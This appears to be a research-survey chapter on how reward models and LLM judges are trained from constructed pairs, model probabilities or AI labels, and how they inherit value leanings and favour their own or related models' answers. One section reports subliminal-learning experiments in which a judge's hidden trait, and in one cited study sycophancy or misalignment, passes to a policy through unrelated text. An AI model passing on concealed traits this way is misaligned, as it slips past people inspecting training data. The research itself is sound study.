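In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge model at Meta on pairs of this kind. A language model answered each of 20,582 reasoning tasks that people had typed into a chatbot, then wrote a slightly different instruction and a good answer to that instruction. If a user asks for the causes of a war, the altered instruction might ask for its consequences. The second answer reads well but doesn't answer the original request, so it counts as the worse one.

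The judge then assessed each pair up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time. The team kept one assessment that picked the intended winner and dropped the pair if there was none. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept assessments, used the improved model to assess the pairs again, and repeated the cycle. The filter checks only the final choice, so an assessment with bad reasoning can be kept if its choice is right.

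After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent. The paper compares this with 85.6 per cent for the same Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations. But that figure comes from a single round of training. The team also repeated the training with the human labels:

| Training data for the judge | After one round | Best round |
|---|---|---|
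| Constructed pairs | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Human labels from HelpSteer2 | 85.6% | 87.0% |

Training on human labels gave a higher score after one round and a slightly lower score at the end. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score instead of a written judgement, reached 88.8 per cent when trained on HelpSteer2. Constructed pairs therefore roughly matched human labels on this benchmark.

The judge's agreement with people improved much less. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human votes, agreement rose from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent after five rounds of training. On held-out human ratings from HelpSteer2, it rose from 65.5 to 71.0 per cent. Most of the RewardBench gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 per cent, and from safety. On reasoning, the judge ended at 81.0 per cent, below the 86.7 per cent from one round of human labels, even though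 all the constructed pairs came from reasoning tasks. The judge apparently learned more from the altered instructions about noticing when an answer misses the request than about checking an argument. Such a judge would also have an advantage on part of RewardBench 2, whose off-topic answers are made in nearly the same way.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a capable starting model that already reflects human preferences reasonably well, which makes this a Level 1 result. They measured only the judge's accuracy and did not use the judge to train a policy.

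### A matched comparison in video

A stricter test comes from video, where a program can change one property and leave the rest alone. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, started with videos from a strong generator and made a worse copy of each in one of eight ways:

| What the copy gets wrong | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| Motion | Cut the video into six segments and shuffle them; hold frames so that movement stutters; regenerate the movement between fixed frames |
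| Match with the prompt | Change or remove one attribute in the prompt |
| Visual quality | Generate the video in 8 refinement steps instead of 50 |
| Overall quality | Use a weaker generator, in three variants |

People checked 45 pairs of each type and agreed with the intended order 96 per cent of the time. The team then trained a reward model on 160,000 such pairs and compared it with VideoReward, a reward model with the same base model and design that had learned from a larger set of human preferences. The team used no judge model or written criteria to order the constructed pairs, so the new model reaches Level 3, although its base model had been instruction-tuned.

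The table shows how often each reward model picked the video that people preferred, leaving out ties.

| Benchmark | Size | Constructed pairs | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 60.1% | 56.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 61.2% | 66.4% |

The human-trained model wins on three of the four, but the largest of those gaps is only six comparisons. It also has an advantage on VideoGen-RewardBench because its training data included videos from the same generators.

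That familiarity may explain its loss on VBench-2.0. The benchmark uses four generators, two of which were missing from VideoReward's training data. VideoReward rated both unfamiliar generators lower than people did and both familiar ones higher. For example, people preferred Sora's videos in 62 per cent of comparisons, while VideoReward preferred them in 48 per cent. With four generators, this pattern could arise by chance one time in eight. But Li, He and colleagues also found that a predictor given only the names of the two generators, and not the videos, matches people's choices 74 to 78 per cent of the time on three of these benchmarks. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising the generator instead of judging the video. Five of the eight constructed changes use the same generator for both videos, so a reward model can't learn this shortcut from them.

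The team also used each reward model to train a video generator and asked people to compare the results. People preferred the generator trained with constructed pairs 56.2 per cent of the time. Raters made 240 judgements, three for each of 80 pairs of videos. The margin of error would be about six points if the judgements were independent, but repeated judgements of the same pair are not. The result is consistent with a tie or a modest advantage for constructed pairs, and makes a large disadvantage unlikely.

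### Faults that people notice but nobody constructed

A reward model can learn some things, such as frame order, better from constructed pairs than from human preferences. People spotted the shuffled video every time, but VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences, did so only 60.8 per cent of the time. When people compare two separately generated videos, the frames of both are usually in a sensible order, so people's choices contain little information about frame order. The reward model trained on constructed pairs recognised shuffled versions of new videos 84.9 per cent of the time.

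This works only for faults that someone has thought of and can produce reliably. A program can swap a colour, delete a step or make movement stutter. A rule that makes a joke slightly less funny or a condolence letter slightly less tactful is much harder to write. People who compare two complete answers can react to these qualities and to others the researchers never considered. Constructed pairs also reveal little about which of two competent answers is better, because one answer in each pair has been damaged or misses the request. This may be why the judge trained by Wang and colleagues gained so little on MT-Bench.

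The trained video generators provide some evidence of the same limit. On VBench-2.0, the generator trained with constructed pairs scored 49.8 overall and the one trained with VideoReward scored 49.0. The difference comes entirely from one of the 18 categories, consistency between camera angles, where the scores were 70.3 and 33.4. The generator trained with VideoReward did better at showing people interacting (62.0 against 55.8) and at changing spatial relationships (47.8 against 36.2). None of the eight constructed changes targets either of these directly. Some categories contain few videos, so the differences within individual categories are uncertain.

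A generator can also fail to learn to avoid a fault that its reward model detects. The reward model had become much better at detecting shuffled frames, but the generator trained with it scored 17.7 on understanding the order of movements, down from 19.9 before training. The version trained with VideoReward scored 17.1.

### A reward in the model's own probabilities

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as imitating the writers' behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Applied to a language model, it turns the model's probabilities into a reward without any comparisons.

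The derivation assumes that writers usually choose good tokens, with some randomness. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $Q(s,a)$ the long-run value of choosing it. The probability of the token is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a'} e^{\,Q(s,a')}.$$

The value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the text it leads to, $s'$. So $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, and the reward for one token is

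$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

When we add this up over a whole answer, the values in the middle cancel. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is

$$R(x,y) = \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the reward ranks answers by their probability under the model. If one answer has a probability of 0.03 and another 0.01, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first will win 75 per cent of the time.

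The weak point is the assumption about writers, because people repeat common misconceptions more often than obscure facts, and this reward doesn't distinguish popularity from quality. It also tends to score short answers higher, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

Training a model against its own probabilities also makes it more likely to give whichever answer it already favoured, which helps only if that answer was the better one. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)^{1+1/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, a model that splits 60 to 40 between two answers moves to 69 to 31.

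Li, Fan and colleagues, who built the caption scorer described earlier, also tested using a model's raw probabilities to judge answers. On VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons between answers about images, three sizes of Qwen3-VL scored between 52.5 and 56.9 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Probabilities were more useful for choosing among 16 answers to hard questions about photographs. When a larger model had written the answers, picking the one to which the smallest model gave the highest probability was 76.0 per cent accurate, compared with 66.8 per cent for a majority vote. The smallest model's probabilities helped because the larger model was often confidently wrong on these questions. For captions, the probabilities mostly reflected wording. The original caption scored higher than an equally true edited version 91 per cent of the time.

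Rewards of this kind may work better alongside human preferences than as a replacement for them. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a related method at Google DeepMind to fine-tune language models. Their analysis suggests that the extracted rewards could make reward functions more robust by linking imitation more closely with preference-based training. This approach would still use human preference data.

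### Moral judgements without moral labels

A model's probabilities can also be used to label a whole dataset at once. ICM, or Internal Coherence Maximization, the labelling procedure in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, does this for claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which need a label of true or false. ICM looks for the set of labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ that maximises

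$$\sum_{i} \ln P(\ell_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) \;-\; \text{penalty for contradictions}.$$

A label scores well if the model predicts it after seeing the other labelled claims. The search begins with a few random labels, proposes changes, and keeps those that raise the score. It occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The penalty rules out combinations such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A".

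The researchers used four models with no instruction tuning or preference training, which puts the method near Level 4. For every model, the labels matched the human ones on at least 81 per cent of a sample of 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. Models fine-tuned on these labels did about as well as those fine-tuned on human labels.

On a second dataset, ETHICS, ICM raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67 to 96 per cent for everyday moral judgements, but only from 49 to 60 per cent for utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. The method is thought to work only for concepts already prominent in the model, and everyday morality is probably more prominent in ordinary text than fine comparisons of pleasure.

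The final reward model picked the morally better judgement 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy of the model trained on human labels. The policy trained with it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained with the human-labelled reward model. That large a win is surprising because the two reward models were about equally accurate, and the paper's text doesn't identify who or what judged the comparisons. The accuracy figures are more informative, because they show that a pretrained model can reproduce many widely shared moral judgements without labels, although it may have seen these public datasets during pretraining.

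Labels can be coherent and still reflect what most people would approve of rather than what is right. Either standard could produce a consistent set of labels, the two would agree on most everyday claims, and nothing in the formula favours the second over the first.

### A scorer inside a frozen model

The caption scorer of Li, Fan and colleagues combines the two ideas, because it learns from constructed pairs but reads one layer of a frozen model. The score is

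$$s(x,y) = w^{\mathsf T}\,\bar h(x,y),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the layer's activations over the answer and $w$ is a list of weights, 2,048 of them in the smallest version. Everything else the scorer knows about images and language comes from the original model.

The best layer was never the last one, and in the largest model it was 12 layers below the top. The team used Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, so they count only the other two benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and MMRB2, as independent tests. On VL-RewardBench, the largest scorer reached 72.4 per cent, ahead of the 65.8 per cent published for GPT-4o. On MMRB2, it was roughly level with GPT-4o, but its 59.9 per cent was below the 64.6 per cent that the same Qwen model reached when prompted to act as a judge. The study includes no reward model trained on human preferences, so it can't show whether the scorer matches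 one.

Its main contribution is an account of what constructed pairs teach. In an idealised version of the training, with no limit on the form of the scorer, the best possible score is

$$s^{\star}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of original captions, $q$ is the distribution of altered, worse copies, and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. The reward measures how much more a caption resembles the originals than the altered copies, and does not separately measure whether the caption is true.

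If the worse caption always comes from another picture, the scorer learns to match captions about horses with pictures of horses, but it can give "two brown horses" and "two blue horses" the same score. A scorer trained only on such pairs got 99 per cent of them right but did no better than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. Changing one fact in the caption teaches the scorer to tell such captions apart, even if some originals are wrong. In the team's simplified example, if 90 per cent of originals are correct and each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse, the correct version scores $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ points higher.

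The team then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to split the edited-caption pairs into two sets, and trained a scorer on each. One set had edits that clearly lowered the CLIP score. The other had edits that the score didn't reflect, often because they came after CLIP's length limit in a long caption.

| Test | Edits CLIP missed | Edits CLIP registered |
|---|---|---|
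| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two scorers are practically tied on the first benchmark, which the team also used to choose the layer. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have no reason to choose one over the other, but the scorers differ by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the picture) and by about as much in the opposite direction on reasoning.

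### How far the pairs determine the reward

These results suggest that whoever designs the pairs also determines what the reward model will value, often unintentionally. In the clearest example, Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer captions written by people to captions that a model wrote for the same pictures. It chose the better answer in only 36 per cent of comparisons on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and it picked captions with more hallucinations than a random choice would have. The scorer had learned to recognise human authorship, which is useless or even harmful when a model has written both answers.

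The pattern also appears in text. When Wang and colleagues built pairs from right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, their judge's accuracy on reasoning rose from 78.5 to 83.0 per cent, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions stayed at about 59 per cent. Altered instructions had raised chat accuracy to about 70 per cent after a single round. Asking a model for a bad answer gave an overall RewardBench score of 80.7 per cent, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions.

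This applies to human preference data too. People may have judged every pair of videos honestly, but someone decided which generators to compare, and VideoReward seems to have learned which generators tended to win as well as the qualities people liked. Even with human labels, it is still necessary to check what else differs between the two answers.

However, changing one fact per caption, three facts or every editable word made less than a point of difference on either benchmark. About two thirds of the edited captions had exactly the same length as the original, and the rest were shorter, so the team had largely removed length as a clue. Even so, with the same recipe, the scorer built on the smallest Qwen model tended to score shorter answers higher, while the one built on the 8-billion-parameter model tended to score longer answers higher. In the safety and bias category of Multimodal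 RewardBench, where length is a strong clue, the smaller scorer got 99.8 per cent and the larger one 18.7. When the training pairs carry no clear signal about a feature, the base model can determine which way the reward leans, and a developer who inspects only the pairs won't see it.

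## Values that come from the judge and the base model

A base model can pass on to a reward model both a preference for short or long answers and a leaning on moral or political questions that the training pairs barely cover. Human labels don't prevent this, because a reward model trained on them usually starts from a language model's weights too. With AI feedback, a leaning can also enter through the labels, since the judge model's own leaning may affect which answers it picks. If the judge and the reward model share a leaning, the judge's labels may confirm it where human labels would have corrected it.

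### What reward models inherit

A reward model can score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study used this method on two reward models, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

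Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this difference was systematic. They gave ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, 54 phrasings of a prompt asking for the best or worst thing in the world. They compared the scores the models gave to words from a dictionary psychologists use to measure two kinds of values. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "family" and "friendship".

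For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect values and not just higher scores for certain words regardless of the question. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43, which the team calls a medium effect.

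Both groups of models favoured communion words over agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so those scores may reflect how readily a model accepts the words, whatever the question.

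Scoring single words is also a narrow test. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" won't necessarily prefer the more individualistic advice about caring for an elderly parent. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers several tokens long, but ordinary answers are much longer.

### The difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues traced the leaning back to the base models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. The versions that had only been pretrained showed it too, so the leaning existed before any instruction or preference training.

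The team also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Under the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

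The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. DPO is based on this formula, but the formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if nobody trained one from the other. If we substitute Gemma for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and Llama for $\pi^{\star}$, we get the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\ln(q/p)$, where $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's. The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

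| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A meaningless token | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.91 | about 0 |

To check the weighted score, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". They then compared the copy with the original, and all ten words came out at the top of the list when the prompt had the same format as in training.

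In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so developers can't count on larger base models to remove it.

### How much preference data it takes

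Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from a Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. It then stayed about the same until training ended, after more than 9,500 steps.

The team trained further reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. More data helped, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. The choice between the two datasets mattered little. However, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and its gap from the Llama one didn't close even with the largest amount of data. Two existing reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training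 method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

AI labels are cheap, which makes it easier to collect enough pairs to outweigh the base model's leaning. But that helps only if the labels don't lean the same way. The experiments can't show whether they would, because the team varied the amount and source of the data but didn't compare human and AI labels for the same pairs.

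### When labels change a policy's opinions

Preference labels can change a language model's political stance only when the answers in each pair take different stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The models' stances mostly formed when they learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, while those trained on the synthetic dataset Alpaca became more supportive.

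The team reports that training on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, then made only minimal changes. They say this is because the chosen and rejected answers usually differed in style or length, not in their values. Some of the changes were fairly large, though. After training on UltraFeedback, the average probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, another preference-training method.

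To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained policies on these pairs twice, once with the supporting answer marked as preferred and once with the labels reversed. With DPO, labels favouring support raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53. The reversed labels moved the policy only part of the way towards opposition, which had been unlikely before training. With PPO, which trains against a separate reward model, neither set of labels changed the probability of support by more than 0.02. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model allowed larger changes.

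This experiment changes only the labels and measures a political stance. Because a rule assigned the labels, the experiment doesn't show how far a real judge would lean politically. Real judges can differ, as the three models that Gaebler and colleagues tested did over flattery.

### Traits that pass through meaningless text

A developer may not be able to catch an unwanted leaning by reading the answers that a judge prefers, because a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a model that it is obsessed with cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and fine-tune a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. The later paper attributes the effect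 to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

In that experiment, the model with the trait wrote the training data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, gave it only the role of judge. The policy wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and the judge had a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, because Cloud and colleagues had found stronger effects when the two models had the same architecture. The score of a list $y$ was

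$$\Delta s(y) = \ln P(y \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \ln P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

Suppose one list has log-probabilities of −40.0 with the animal prompt and −40.5 with the neutral one, and another has −38.0 and −37.8. The first list scores 0.5 and the second −0.2, so the first ranks higher even though it is less probable under both prompts. The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring list the rejected one.

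The team trained one policy on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They then gave both policies 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. With a judge that favoured lions, the policy trained on the original labels gave "lion" a higher probability than the reversed-label policy on 96 per cent of the questions, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. The figure was 82 per cent for cats and 52 per cent for pandas.

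This scoring method isolates the effect of the animal prompt by design. The team also tried a method closer to ordinary AI feedback, in which the judge saw two lists in both orders and the probability of its reply determined the label. With the same prompted judge, the figures fell to 12 per cent for lions, 0 for cats and 34 for pandas, so the policy either did not change or moved in the wrong direction. When the judge was also fine-tuned to love the animal, the figures were 84 per cent for lions, 2 for cats and 62 for pandas. Hidden traits can therefore pass through preference labels, but this experiment doesn't show that they reliably do so when a judge compares answers in the usual way.

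Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when the judge scores answers throughout reinforcement learning. Their policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy, prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal, and the reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the text. For each run, they compared the trained policy with a second one whose judge favored a different animal.

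The researchers established a transfer in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judging method, type of text and pair of animals. Training both policies on the average of the two judges' scores removed the effect in the two combinations where they tried it. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. When they sampled written answers in twelve combinations, they saw a shift in two, which could be due to chance. Judges that gave rude or harsh answers higher scores also influenced how Qwen described itself, but the choices implied by its probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. In some cases the policy moved away from the judge's preference.

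The effect also seems to depend on a very close match between the models. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations where the judge came from the other model family, or in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, even though some of those came from the policy's own family. The 8-billion-parameter judges still had the animal preference, but it led them to favour different strings of words or numbers, which didn't move the policy in the same direction. The tests could have missed a small effect, but they suggest that a judge much larger than the policy, which developers often use, is less likely to pass on a trait through meaningless text.

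Ordinary text may not need such a close match. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes training models on pairs from Tulu 2.5, an existing preference dataset, selected by how a biasing prompt shifted another model's outputs. This made several different models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset did. The paper also describes a way to detect such a trait by searching for the system prompt that best explains the labels.

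### Would human labels correct the base model?

The findings on inherited values suggest an argument for human comparisons. People's choices can pull a reward model away from its base model's leaning, while labels from a related judge may leave it in place. The Bradley–Terry loss shows why. If the reward model's score gap between two answers is $\Delta$, and the labels favour the first answer with probability $p$, the slope of the loss is

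$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p.$$

Suppose people are evenly split between advice that stresses family and advice that stresses independence, and the reward model starts with a gap of 1 in favour of family, so it predicts that family will win 73 per cent of the time. With human labels, $p$ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.23, so training shrinks the gap. If a related judge also picks family 73 per cent of the time, the slope is zero and the gap stays at 1 however many labels the developer buys.

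Any reward model can learn that the labels favour family, so a visible preference like this can pass to the reward model without the close match that Kim and Choi's experiments point to. Using a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee a correction. The Qwen-based reward model tested by Christian and colleagues leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, so a Qwen judge might reinforce Gemma's leaning. A Llama judge might push the reward model the other way, but towards Llama's values, which aren't necessarily people's.

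The argument is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would train several reward models from the same base model on the same pairs, varying only whether the labels came from people, a related judge or an unrelated judge, and then measure the models' values. Lee and colleagues did use a related judge, but their raters weren't looking for differences in values, so they could have missed a shared leaning.

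*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison. The team trained Qwen and Llama models on either HH-RLHF, which has human labels, or UltraFeedback, which is synthetic. They then gave the models situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserved one star out of five, and used the models' choices of what to say to estimate how much weight each put on being informative and on being kind. The base model had a more lasting influence on these priorities than the dataset did. The priorities changed most in the first quarter of training, but those of the Qwen and Llama models didn't converge.

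This suggests that human data doesn't easily override a base model. However, the two datasets contain different prompts and answers as well as different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. All the PPO runs also used the same reward model, which was trained on parts of both datasets.

The study also supports an important reply to the argument, that human data carries values of its own. After training on HH-RLHF, both base models put more weight on kindness and less on being informative than after training on UltraFeedback. Murthy and colleagues link this to HH-RLHF's emphasis on harmlessness. Guidelines can have the same effect, as shown by Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who rewarded evasiveness.

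The 2025 review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes human feedback as low in bias, as Lambert does. That is reasonable when annotators' leanings differ and partly cancel out, though averaging can also hide whose views were outvoted. But a leaning doesn't cancel out if most annotators share it or if it comes from instructions they all follow. Human labels can correct a base model because their values come from outside it, but whether the correction is an improvement depends on who the annotators are and what the developer asked them to reward.

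## Errors that judge and policy share, and those of human raters

The judge's independence from the policy matters for facts as well as values. A judge model related to the policy has learned from much the same text, so it tends to make the same factual mistakes. If both models wrongly classify a drug as safe in pregnancy, the judge will approve the policy's wrong answer and may mark down a correct one.

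A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it shares the policy's errors. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Two judges mark each answer right or wrong, and each makes 200 mistakes, so both are 80 per cent accurate. One judge's mistakes are independent of the policy's, while the other's fall mostly on questions the policy also got wrong.

| Policy's answers | Independent judge approves | Related judge approves |
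|---|---|---|
| 800 right answers | 640 | 740 |
| 200 wrong answers | 40 | 140 |

If a developer kept only the answers a judge approved, 6 per cent of them would be wrong with the independent judge and 16 per cent with the related one, compared with 20 per cent with no judge. The related judge therefore helps little, and in training it would reward the policy for most of the errors the policy already makes.

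### Judges and their own answers

A judge and a policy are most closely related when they are the same model, so that the judge assesses its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people, with each pair shown in both orders. If, for example, GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 0.7 probability of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a probability of 0.6, the total is 1.3. Two unbiased judges would produce a total of 1, so at least one of the models overrates itself. In the study, the total was above 1 for every pair of models.

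GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with their ability to recognise them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but said that the correlation doesn't prove it.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Later studies, such as *Beyond the Surface* (2025), therefore compared a judge's scores for its own answers with separate judgements of their quality. Even then, a judge that picks its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right, rather than biased towards its own.

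Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's, also worse than the rival's, and measured again. They counted only the difference as self-preference. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded this baseline. In the news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. That result comes from only 163 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

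Some models still favoured their own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62 per cent chance of being better than a correct one. That was 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, which implies about 43 per cent for those. The 43 per cent is the larger problem for someone building a reward model. Using a judge that didn't write the answers removes the extra 19 points, but a judge that can't solve the question will still often reward a wrong answer.

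### Judges and their relatives

A judge can favour other models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families answer 194 prompts and judge the answers, though no model judged its own. To separate bias from quality, they compared how much different judges favoured the same answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

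| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did 3 to 8 points better with its own judge. Checking only whether each judge prefers its own family to the others would hide this, because it makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Some of the pairs also had human labels, and taking them into account didn't reduce the family effect.

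Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. On average, a judge assigned tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent. They treat this result as a description, not proof of a cause. It fits the earlier finding that a model's probabilities largely reflect wording. A judge that relies on those probabilities will overrate a related policy's style.

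Training data can create a similar bias between models from different developers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, or student, to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that student gets from the two judges in the comparison. If that average is 50 per cent, a score of 23.6 per cent means the student wins 61.8 per cent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38.2 per cent with the other judge.

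With GPT-4o and Gemini as the two teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

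The effect isn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama as the two teachers, the score was close to zero. It was also low, at 5.2 per cent, when GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers and the small model trained on those labels with DPO. A policy apparently picks up much less of a judge's style from its preferences than from imitating its answers, which is encouraging for AI feedback.

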